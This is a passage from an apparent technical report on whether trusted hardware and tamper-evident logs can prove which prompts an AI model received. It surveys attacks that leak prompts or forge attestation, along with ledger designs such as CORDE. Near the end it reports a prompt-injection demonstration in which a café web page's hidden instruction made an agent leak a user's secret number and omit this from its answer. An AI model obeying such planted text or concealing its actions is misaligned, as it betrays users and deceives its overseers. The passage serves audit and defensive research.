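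Lee and colleagues report that the recovered prompts were more than 90 percent similar to the originals. A protected GPU doesn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and companies that rely on TEEs for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that developers can prevent the attack in the software inside the TEE, which means each service has to fix its own software.

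The standard defense is oblivious RAM, which shuffles a table and adds dummy lookups so that the addresses reveal nothing about the entries. Hornetz and colleagues tried a defense of this kind on Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and considered the delay acceptable because the model still takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues disagree, reporting that even a tuned version made the tokenizer 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Their own system, OTRO, relies on the tokenizer's tables never changing, so it can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others serve lookups. It also tokenizes the next part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the previous part. On a TDX machine with an H100, OTRO matched the speed of an unprotected tokenizer for prompts of the length that commercial services handle, though the host can still see how long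 the prompt is.

A model that runs on the CPU can also leak the text it processes. Some servers save time by skipping the weights of neurons that a token doesn't activate. Suppose "Greet" activates neurons 2 and 7, and "Insult" activates neurons 3 and 7. A host that sees the server read the weights for neurons 3 and 7 can rule out "Greet". In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used page faults to observe 100 neurons in the first layer of models inside TDX. They ran their own copy of each model to rank the likely next words, then chose the first word that matched the observed pattern. This recovered prompts and answers almost word for word, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a common measure of text similarity. The attack slowed the server by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent, but the attacker has to know the underlying model. Servers that read every weight for every token don't leak this way.

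*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a similar leak from lookups in the model's embedding table. A cache attack on a local model recovered its input and output, and would still work if the other layers ran on a GPU.

*SKYFALL* (2026) extracts data from AMD SEV-SNP machines by sampling what they leave in the processor's cache. Developers can measure how much their own programs leak on AMD hardware with *SNPeek* (2025), an open-source toolkit.

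A host that can pause a protected machine after every instruction can read many side channels much more clearly. Intel updated TDX to prevent such pausing, but *TDXploit* restored the ability with an accuracy above 99.99 percent, higher than before the update.

These leaks can spoil an audit even though none of them makes a prompt record false. An operator who reads an evaluator's secret test questions can train the model to answer them well in the next round. The record of that round would be accurate, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

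### Stealing attestation keys with software

Processors save time by working with data before confirming that a program may read it. If the program isn't allowed to, they discard the result, but traces remain in the cache. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, used such traces to read the attestation key of Intel's quoting enclave. With this key, an attacker could sign quotes for enclaves that never existed. Intel updated the processors' microcode, the low-level software inside the chip, and issued new keys. In 2020, SGAxe recovered an attestation key from a fully updated machine, and Intel had to patch its processors again.

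AMD tries to limit such damage by giving each firmware version its own key. The chip repeatedly hashes a secret root seed and gives newer firmware an earlier value in the chain. In simplified form, version 20 gets the seed after 235 hashes and version 10 gets it after 245. An attacker who breaks into version 20 can hash its value ten more times to get version 10's, but nobody can reverse the hashes to get version 20's value from version 10's. A verifier who insists on version 20 is therefore safe from flaws in version 10, as long as the root seed stays secret.

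Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their software-only attack, BadFuse, starts from outdated firmware and lets the attacker sign reports for any firmware version, including the latest.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it didn't need to act, because BadFuse depends on an earlier attack called MilanLaunchy. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, firmware released since 2021 prevents that attack. This reply is unconvincing for an audit, because the operator chooses the firmware and can reinstall the old version, steal the seed and then sign reports that list the new version. An auditor who suspects the operator should reject attestation reports from Milan chips.

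Keys have also leaked from phones. In 2019, a researcher at NCC Group used a side channel to recover a signing key from the secure world of a Nexus 5X, and the chip's maker, Qualcomm, released a fix. In 2022, researchers in Tel Aviv showed that a mistake in Samsung's use of encryption exposed keys that should never have left the secure world. The mistake affected an estimated 100 million Galaxy phones, and Samsung had patched it the year before. An attacker who stole such a key could forge the response proofs that FlexServe produces for a model on a phone.

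### Changing the computation with software

An operator can also cause errors in a protected program without touching the hardware. Plundervolt (2019) used a software control to lower the voltage of Intel processors until some multiplications in an SGX enclave gave wrong results, then recovered encryption keys from those results. Intel's fix disables the voltage control, and a verifier can confirm through attestation that it is off. CLKSCREW (2017) had already used clock speed and voltage to cause errors in a Nexus 6 phone. It recovered a key from the phone's secure world and made the secure world accept code with a false signature. Phone makers couldn't simply remove the controls because they save battery power.

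CacheWarp (2023) made AMD processors discard recent writes, so a protected machine continued with old data. Researchers used it to log in without a password. *StackWarp* shifts the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its temporary data and the place to continue after a function ends. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* confirms the flaw and announces a fix. Another flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode that changed what the processor's instructions do. AMD patched it, and a confidential virtual machine can check in its attestation report that the patch is active.

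Attacks that let the operator write directly to protected memory are more dangerous for a prompt record than random errors, which are poorly suited to replacing one exact prompt with another. SEV-SNP relies on a table of who owns each page of memory, which AMD's security processor sets up when the machine starts. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected the processor's setup writes inside the chip, which left the table unprotected. The hypervisor could then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports.

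*BreakFAST* (2026), from XCA's project on the links between a chip's components, describes how a hypervisor can make the security processor change protected settings. The attack forged reports and turned on debug mode every time. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so the processor's startup checks pass even though the protections are missing. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior and SKYFALL both expose data, and that Mior can also change memory and forge reports.

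An operator with this kind of access could overwrite the token list after the logger had hashed it. Copying the request into private memory first would no longer help, because the host could write there too.

### Encryption that repeats itself

SGX on server processors, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address, under the same key, always gives the same encrypted value. Suppose a protected program writes a series of secret bits to one address, and someone records the encrypted values on the wires between the processor and the memory:

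| Write | Secret bit | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9c41 |
| 2 | 1 | 3fe8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9c41 |
| 4 | 0 | 9c41 |

The observer can't decrypt 9c41 but can see that writes 1, 3 and 4 are the same. If they learn that the first bit was 0, they know the other three.

Signing keys can leak in this way. To save time, signing software often prepares a table of intermediate results and uses pieces of a secret number to choose entries from it. An observer who recognizes the encrypted entries learns which ones the software chose, and can reconstruct the secret number and then the private key. Constant-time code, the usual defense against side channels, doesn't prevent this. It makes the software take the same steps whatever the secret is, but the data still repeats.

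The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose a private buffer still contains "Insult me" from an earlier request. The logger writes "Greet me" over it and hashes the new text while that text is in the cache. If an attacker discards the write on its way to memory, the model may later read "Insult me". The old text decrypts correctly, so the processor raises no error.

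Early SGX processors protected against both problems, but only for a small amount of memory. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The change lets an enclave hold a whole language model, but it also makes the enclave easier to attack physically.

### Attacks on the memory bus

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn which memory an enclave was using by recording the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus, which connects the processor to memory. The recording equipment was thought to cost about $170,000, which kept most attackers away, but later attacks cost far less.

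*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports an attack that cost about $10 and required one-time access to a memory module. The attack made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so a hypervisor barred from one address could use the other. This was enough to break SEV-SNP's attestation. SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX on server chips now check for such duplicate addresses.

Battering RAM (2025) got around the check with an interposer, a small board between the processor and the memory. The board behaves normally while the machine starts, then later redirects protected addresses. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old data on SGX and SEV-SNP machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers' university, KU Leuven, puts the cost at less than 50 euros.

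WireTap, published in the same month, is a passive attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it extracted the SGX attestation key using less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the post by the engineer at Ritual, says the extraction took under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged quote to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret that its machines share.

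TEE.fail followed on October 28, 2025 and has the most serious consequences for prompt records. It was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. For less than $1,000, Chuang and colleagues recorded encrypted memory traffic on Intel and AMD machines. From fully updated Intel machines, they extracted the processor's certified key, which is used to certify attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote without a TEE.

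As a demonstration, researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. Intel's verification procedure accepted it with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. An engineer at Ritual says the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Chuang and colleagues also combined a forged TDX quote with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. They used this against two applications built on dstack, the software behind NEAR AI's and Phala's services. One of them, an interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

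An operator who did the same could forge a TDX quote that passes every check by copying the approved model server's measurement and filling in the right nonce and prompt hash. Including the GPU's token in the CPU's quote, as PAL*M does, doesn't help when the forger can sign the CPU's quote.

In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. A feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor was on, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading signals on the memory wires. An attacker could therefore steal the key a model server uses to sign its records, even if the attestation key is safe. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside research.

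De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited the missing freshness with a device that drops selected writes to memory. The device runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. On TDX, they used it to switch a protected machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must also control the server's software, which an operator already does.

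The table groups the main server attacks by what they give someone who wants to falsify a record:

| Attack | Main gain | Hardware | Access | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Prompt text | Three recent generations of Xeon with TDX | Software | Developers can hide the tokenizer's lookups |
| SparSEEty | Prompt and answer text | TDX, if the server skips inactive neurons | Software | Read every weight |
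| SKYFALL | Data from protected machines | AMD with SEV-SNP | Software | AMD assigned CVE-2026-40671 |
| Foreshadow, SGAxe | Attestation key | Intel chips with SGX, from the Skylake generation (2015) | Software | Microcode updates and new keys |
| BadFuse | Seed of the attestation keys | AMD Milan | Software | AMD sees no need to act |
| WireTap | Attestation key | Third-generation Xeon | Physical | Outside Intel's threat model |
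| TEE.fail | Key that certifies attestation keys (Intel); signing keys (AMD) | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Physical and software | Outside both vendors' threat models |
| Plundervolt | Faulty calculations | Intel Core chips with SGX, from Skylake | Software | Update disables the voltage control |
| CacheWarp | Discarded writes | First three generations of AMD EPYC | Software | Patched for the third |
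| StackWarp | Altered stack pointer | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Software | Patched |
| Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior | Changed memory and forged reports | AMD with SEV-SNP; BreakFAST confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Software | AMD acknowledged Fabricked and BreakFAST |
| BadRAM | Changed memory | AMD with SEV-SNP | Physical, once | Check for duplicate addresses |
| Battering RAM | Changed memory | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Outside Intel's threat model |
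| DDRop | Old data in place of new; forged TDX reports | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical and software | Current memory encryption has no freshness check |

### What the vendors promise

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and doesn't protect against changed or replayed data. It said it had stated these limits in 2021 and would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Newer Xeon chips have an integrity mode that can help against redirected addresses. Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also places the attack outside the threat model and plans no fix. Existing processors may never get a fix, because Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't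 change the memory encryption.

The vendors' position is reasonable for their usual customer, a company that rents a machine from a large cloud provider. The engineer at Ritual points out that Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and remove it, and several people would probably notice. An attack through firmware is harder to notice, since a single insider might manage it.

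Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs precisely so that nobody has to trust the operator. An audit of a provider that owns its machines has the same problem, because the guards work for the party under inspection. The value of the hardware therefore depends heavily on the opponent:

- A careless provider won't attack its own memory bus. It may forget to install updates, so the auditor should check the version data in each quote and reject outdated firmware.
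- A dishonest provider that rents machines from an independent cloud company can't reach the hardware or the hypervisor. It would need an accomplice in the cloud company for nearly all of these attacks.
- A dishonest provider that owns its data center has physical access, full control of the software and plenty of time. $1,000 and 15 minutes are no obstacle for a company that could lose a lawsuit or a license.
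- A state can do all of this and also develop attacks that nobody has published.

The dishonest provider can buy one processor of the right type, extract its key in a laboratory and sign records for the whole data center, all without tampering with the server that handles the prompts. A verifier can prevent this by accepting quotes only from listed chips, but the provider can still attack a chip on the list. The verifier therefore has to rely on proof of each machine's location and on seals that show whether anyone has opened it.

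### Revoking a stolen key

If Intel or AMD learns that someone has stolen a chip's key, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers who download the current revocation list will reject new quotes from that chip. But the theft is hard to detect, because a forged quote has as valid a signature as a genuine one, and an operator who steals its own chip's key has no reason to report it.

Revocation also casts doubt on old records. Suppose an auditor learns in June that an operator extracted a key in March. The operator can't have used that key to forge quotes the auditor received in January, but if it handed over January's quotes in May, it could have forged them. Auditors should therefore collect quotes, or at least their hashes, as soon as possible. Even then, they may know only when somebody discovered the theft, not when it happened.

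After a software attack, the vendor can repair the flaw and issue new keys only to updated machines. New keys do not stop a bus attack, because the operator can steal them in the same way as the old ones.

### Quotes from two vendors

A verifier could require that an Intel machine and an AMD machine process the same prompt and both sign the result. An attacker would then have to break two different designs. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being broken, the chance that both were broken would be 1 percent.

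This works best against flaws that affect only one vendor, such as BadFuse. It does much less against an operator with physical access, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both vendors' chips. Two machines in the same building also have the same owner. The engineer at Ritual argues that integrity checks get stronger as independent operators join, since one honest operator can expose a wrong result. Each additional operator also weakens privacy by adding another place where the prompt could leak. The verifier also has to allow for small rounding differences between chips.

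An NVIDIA GPU already adds a second vendor's signature, but that signature doesn't cover the prompt.

### Seals and memory inside the chip

A tamper-evident enclosure could make bus attacks harder to hide. It would have to surround the processor, the memory modules and the connections between them, where an interposer would be installed. Sensors could erase the machine's keys if somebody opened the enclosure, and an inspector could compare the seals with photographs from the last visit.

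The inspector would need to seal the machine before the operator could extract its key. Replacing a failed memory module also requires opening the enclosure, so with thousands of servers, inspectors might have to attend repairs every week or accept that some machines lose their certified status. A state may also be able to copy a seal.

De Meulemeester and Wilke describe two remedies that are more fundamental. Stronger encryption could detect changed and old data, but Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned it. Placing the memory inside the processor's package would leave no exposed bus, but it limits a machine's memory and prevents later upgrades. If GPUs such as the H100, whose memory is already inside the package, could sign hashes of prompts, those records would be harder to attack with an interposer.

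### The vendor's own keys

Every quote depends on a root key held by the chip's vendor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. This helps a verifier who distrusts the operator but trusts Intel or AMD. Anyone with the vendor's root key could certify a processor that doesn't exist, and no inspection of the data center would reveal the forgery.

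The engineer at Ritual speculates that Intel and AMD also keep secret key material for every processor they ship. If they do, a government could try to obtain it. The engineer points to national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. By law, these letters cover only certain kinds of customer records, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different legal basis, but any vendor within a government's reach could still face one.

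In an agreement between two states, this risk affects both sides. Suppose American inspectors check a Chinese data center that uses Intel processors. The inspectors worry that the host has stolen a key from one of its chips, while the host worries that the US government could use Intel's keys to forge a quote for a forbidden prompt and then accuse the host of breaking the agreement. Neither side could settle the dispute from the quote, because a forgery made with a genuine key passes every check.

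Chips that both states could inspect would reduce this dependence. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that derives its keys from tiny physical variations in each chip, so no vendor has to store them. The engineer at Ritual expects this to take years, and the signing component alone is a four-year research program.

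## Keeping the log complete and unaltered

Even if nobody has broken the hardware, a signed record proves only that one entry is genuine. In the payroll example, the user's sixth attempt got the program out of the model, and the log could hold perfectly genuine records of the first five. Premise 8 requires a log that is complete and that nobody has altered. An auditor needs four properties from such a log, and a TEE can't provide all of them:

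- Integrity means that no entry has changed since the logger wrote it. The TEE's signature lets the auditor check this.
- Order means that the entries appear in the sequence in which the logger wrote them. The TEE can number or link them, as long as it remembers the last one.
- Completeness means that no entry is missing. The TEE can ensure this only for prompts that reach it, and only if it can tell whether the disk has returned the latest version of the log.
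- Availability means that the auditor can get the log at all, which a TEE can't ensure.

### Three prompts in a chain

The simplest way to link entries is a hash chain. The logger hashes each prompt together with the previous hash, then signs the result, called the head, along with its position in the log.

Take a toy hash that multiplies the old head by 7, adds a number for the prompt, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose "Greet me", "Insult me" and "Again" have the numbers 12, 5 and 8. Starting from 0, the heads are 12, then 89 (7 × 12 + 5), then 25 (7 × 89 + 8 is 631, which leaves 25). The operator can edit the stored log but can't sign a new head:

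| What the operator does | Heads the auditor computes | Heads the logger signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 89, 25 | 12, 89, 25 | Match |
| Changes the second prompt's number to 6 | 12, 90, 32 | 12, 89, 25 | Mismatch from position 2 |
| Deletes the second prompt | 12, 92 | 12, 25 | Mismatch, and position 2 is missing |
| Cuts off the third prompt | 12, 89 | 12, 89 | Match |

The auditor doesn't detect the cut in the last row because the first two entries were once the whole log, and the logger signed the head 89 then. To detect it, the auditor has to know from another source that the log had reached position 3 or that its head was 25.

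The logger could send the auditor its latest head every minute. The operator could block these messages, but the auditor would notice that they had stopped. If each answer also came with the current head, a user holding the head for position 3 could show that a log ending at position 2 is incomplete, although the user who obtained the payroll program has little reason to do so.

### Merkle trees

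To check an old entry in a hash chain against the latest head, an auditor has to recompute every head in between. A Merkle tree, which Duddu and He use to share one quote among many records, shortens the check by hashing records in pairs. The few hashes that connect one entry to the tree's root are its inclusion proof. In a log of about a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doesn't reveal anybody else's prompt.

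A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root of a log with four entries, and the log has since gained two more, with hashes E and F. The new root is the hash of the old root and Hash(E, F). The operator supplies Hash(E, F), and the auditor hashes the saved root with it and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the two wouldn't match. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes.

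Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe such logs for the certificates that identify websites in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. They intend browsers and other clients eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force issuers to log every certificate. A draft of the standard that the IETF published in 2021 adds that anyone who holds a log's signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, that is evidence that it has operated incorrectly.

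A model service could copy this rule by having the user's software reject any answer that arrives without an inclusion proof. This would protect users who want a record, but it would not stop a user and an operator who both prefer to have none.

### When the disk returns an old log

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) explains why a TEE can't easily tell which log entry was its last. Its protected memory is erased when it restarts, so it has to keep its data on the operator's disk. Encryption and signatures let it check that the data is genuine, but an old copy passes the same checks as the latest one. Presenting the old copy is called a rollback. For example, the messaging service Signal limits how many times someone can guess a user's PIN, and keeps the count in storage. A dishonest cloud company could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again.

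A prompt logger has the same weakness. The operator can copy the disk after the logger records "Insult me", let the model process "Again", cut the power, restore the copy and restart the logger. The logger then signs a harmless prompt as entry 3. An auditor who knows only how many entries to expect won't notice the change, because the log still has three. Only someone who kept the original third head can tell that the operator replaced an entry.

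A trusted counter, which can only go up, can reveal the rollback. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the procedure. The program raises the counter each time it saves its data and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the server crashes after raising the counter but before saving, the values differ even without an attack. The counter also belongs to one machine, so moving the log to another requires help from a trusted party.

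Suitable counters are hard to find. Intel had deprecated SGX counters by 2023, and *CRISP* (2024) reports that they were too slow and limited to be practical. It also reports that counters in separate security chips are slow and wear out. Counters in some flash storage last longer.

Nimble replaces the hardware counter with several small programs, called endorsers, that run in separate TEEs. Each keeps the latest head in protected memory. A reader sends a nonce, and a majority of the endorsers must sign it together with that head. With three endorsers, two must confirm each new entry and two must answer each reader. Any two pairs overlap, so at least one endorser that answers has confirmed the latest entry. An endorser that restarts loses its memory and drops out, and no endorser has a command to return to an earlier head.

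Nimble also lets a program recover from a crash partway through an update. The program first saves its new data with the next number, then adds a hash of the data to the ledger. If the disk is one step ahead after a restart, the program finishes the interrupted update. If the ledger is ahead, someone has returned old data. Angel and colleagues formally verified the core protocol. With records in memory, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests per second, taking around 3 milliseconds each. With Microsoft's cloud storage, it handled about 3,000 writes per second, taking 30 milliseconds each.

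*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder et al., 2023) describes CCF, a larger system that runs the whole application in replicated TEEs. One node adds entries to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. An entry is committed once a majority of nodes hold both the entry and a signed root that covers it. A node that crashes has to rejoin as a new node and fetch the current log from the others, rather than resume from its disk.

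If most CCF nodes fail at once, the service can restart from a single surviving copy, possibly without some committed entries. The restarted service has a new public key, so users can tell that it was restarted. The members of the consortium that governs the service must also approve the restart, by majority vote under the default rules. An auditor with a seat in the consortium would therefore hear about every such restart and every change to the approved code.

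Existing software can get similar protection without being rewritten. *Rollbaccine* (2025) intercepts a program's disk writes and copies them to other machines. Operators sometimes have good reason to restore an earlier state, for example after a failed update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a way to keep such rollbacks auditable.

All of these systems depend on the memory of running TEEs. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. The DDRop device, which makes a server's memory lose selected writes, might be able to return a ledger node to an old head without a restart. An operator who owns every node could do this to a majority of them.

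### Split views and outside witnesses

An operator can also deceive an auditor by keeping two ledgers that both run the approved code and pass attestation. The operator sends ordinary prompts to the first and embarrassing ones to the second, then shows the auditor only the first. This is a split view, in which different readers see different logs and each log passes its own checks.

Readers can catch a split view by comparing the roots they received, or they can leave the comparison to witnesses. These are outside parties who remember the last root they signed and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Once a witness has signed a root covering one version of entry 3, it won't sign a root covering another. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) applies this to website certificates, with other parties who check that a log is operating correctly, add their signatures,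 and may keep a full copy.

Witnesses see only hashes, so they don't learn the prompts. They don't rely on the chip, so a stolen attestation key isn't enough to rewrite what they have signed. This makes them attractive for an agreement between two states, each of which could run its own witness. However, witnesses have to be online and independent of the operator, and the newest entries are unprotected until the witnesses sign them. Witnesses also can't detect a second ledger that nobody shows them, so the auditor needs a reliable way to learn which ledger the model server uses.

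### CORDE

CORDE, a system from November 2026, provides that link. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues designed it for AI agents that handle private data in a TEE but sometimes have to send some of it out, for example in a web search (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026). Under its "confine or declare" rule, data stays inside the TEE unless the service first records the data's exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect.

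The model runs in one TEE and the ledger in another. When the ledger starts, it generates a key pair and never releases the private key. The public key then serves as the ledger's identity:

1. Before sending a prompt, the user's software attests the model service and asks it which ledger code and which ledger key it uses. Both must match published values, and the service can't change them afterwards.
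2. When the agent wants to send data out, the service submits a record to that ledger.
3. The ledger gives the record the next number in that user's sequence, commits it, and returns a confirmation.
4. Only then does the data leave.
5. Later, the user requests their records with a fresh nonce. The ledger signs the nonce and the latest number, n, and the user checks that records 1 to n are all there and all signed under the same ledger key.

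The signed n shows whether the end of the log has been cut off, and the nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old n. Checking that the key is the same in steps 1 and 5 exposes a split view, because a second ledger would have a different key.

Saved conversations could have provided a way around this if another copy of the model service, connected to a different ledger, had opened them while the user was offline. The ledger therefore holds the keys to saved conversations and gives them only to approved model services connected to it.

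In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to pass the number on. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so. The agent obeyed, and its answer contained only the opening hours. CORDE didn't stop the leak, but the user could find the request, including the secret number, in the log.

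To enforce the rule, a software library gives private data a special type. The functions that send data out accept only a second type, which the library creates after the ledger has confirmed the record. An automated checker looked for ways around this in 41,622 low-level program statements and finished in under eight minutes. The checker didn't cover vLLM, which the user has to trust.

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with a protected H100 running Qwen3-32B and a ledger of three CCF nodes on AMD hardware. The agent attempted 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify. With the ledger, the average task time rose 0.44 percent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. The agent solved the same 96 tasks either way. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched a record in the ledger.

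The percentage is small because the tasks are long. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, which would add roughly 2 percent to a two-second chat answer.

The design has several assumptions that matter more for an audit than for its intended use:

- The provider avoids any misconduct that users could detect, because it wants to keep their trust. A provider facing a lawsuit or the loss of its license may prefer a suspicious gap to a damaging entry.
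- The TEE hardware works, nobody can copy or roll back the ledger's running memory, and someone competent has reviewed the code.
- Users have a trustworthy source for the ledger's public key. If the provider could give the auditor one key and its customers another, the split view would return.
- The ledger survives. If too many nodes fail, CORDE can't recover the log, and users may be unable to tell an accident from deliberate destruction.

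### Recording the prompt before the model runs

CORDE records what leaves the TEE, and a private prompt that stays inside never appears in its ledger. To show what a model read, the same rule has to apply at the other end. This adaptation is an inference from CORDE's design, and Shiina and colleagues didn't test it. The model server would commit each prompt before the model runs:

1. The server prepares the final token list and sends its hash to the ledger.
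2. The ledger commits the hash and returns a signed position.
3. The server checks the confirmation and only then gives the tokens to the GPU.
4. When the model finishes, the server commits a second entry with a hash of the answer, then releases the answer.

The order matters because an operator might send the payroll request 20 times and keep only a refusal. If the server logged each run only after it finished, the operator could read an answer and cut the power before the entry was saved. With the new order, each of the 20 prompts is in the ledger before the model answers it. A power cut leaves a prompt without an answer, and the auditor can count these unanswered prompts. A few are normal, but crashes that happen mostly on requests about computer security need an explanation.

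The ledger in the CORDE tests handled at most about 880 records per second. A busy service could combine requests in a Merkle tree and commit only the root to the ledger. At 10,000 requests per second, a new root every 50 milliseconds would cover 500 requests, so the ledger would receive only 20 entries per second. Batching would delay each request by an average of 25 milliseconds.

An auditor also needs the records numbered in a single sequence for the whole service. CORDE numbers each user's records separately, which lets users check their own but doesn't reveal how many users there are. Shiina and colleagues suggest giving each customer its own ledger to increase capacity, but the auditor would then need a complete list of ledger keys. A run on a machine that never contacts any ledger would still go unrecorded.

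### Who may read the log

Many customers want to avoid a complete log of prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a confidential service should let customers verify that their data "is not saved, copied or logged in a way that allows subsequent access". Miller notes that Phala uses its TEEs partly as evidence that it keeps no customer data. OpenAI also began testing a private inference service with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

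The conflict between privacy and inspection became a commercial issue in 2026, when Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a system that it said made such retention unnecessary. In September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, which stores the data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends the customer warnings.

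OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's system, Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related requests together because a single request may not reveal a harmful plan. The text stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text, for instance to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

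Limited signals still reveal some information. With eight categories and four levels of severity, each signal could carry five bits, so 1,000 reviews of one customer's data could reveal up to 5,000 bits. Shiina and colleagues list this gradual leakage as an open problem.

A bigger drawback for a prompt record is that an alert isn't a copy of the prompt. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that the system detects abuse but doesn't provide a forensic record, and that OpenAI doesn't claim it does. In Gogia's view, the work of keeping evidence has moved to the customer.

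A verifier could instead receive the full text of every prompt, encrypted so that only the verifier can read it. This gives the strongest evidence but the weakest privacy, since one stolen key would expose every prompt. CCF splits the key to its private records into shares, and a minimum number of consortium members must combine theirs to recover it. A prompt log could similarly require, say, three of five parties, including the auditor and a customer representative, to agree before anyone reads an entry.

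A third possibility is to log only hashes and disclose a sample. The auditor picks random entries after the ledger has committed them, and whoever holds the text has to produce it. If 1 percent of the entries break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry in a million does, the chance is 0.03 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a provider's routine practices, but it is unlikely to find a single important request.

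Someone also has to keep the text. If customers keep it, the hash prevents them from altering a prompt before handing it over, but they can still claim to have lost it. The auditor should therefore agree in advance on a penalty for missing text.

The right method depends on whose prompts they are. A safety evaluator writes the test questions, so it can keep their full text without harming anyone's privacy. A regulator looking into one refused loan needs a single entry, which the bank can disclose and the regulator can check against its hash. An inspector who has to search millions of strangers' prompts for a few forbidden ones has a harder task. An attested review program could read every prompt committed to the ledger and sign its verdict on each, along with the entry's position and hash. The inspector could then confirm that the program had covered every entry and ask to read only the ones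 it flagged.

The inspector would then depend on the judgment of the review program and of every later version. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk about OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. An update could quietly make the program ignore a whole category of prompts, so the inspector would have to approve each new version before the ledger accepted its verdicts.

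## Model runs outside the attested machine

A log can hold every prompt that reached its TEE and still omit much of what a data center does. In the payroll example, the operator could send the user's sixth attempt to a machine without a logger, and neither the ledger nor its witnesses would have a record of it. Premise 9 therefore requires every run of the model to happen on a machine that produces quotes.

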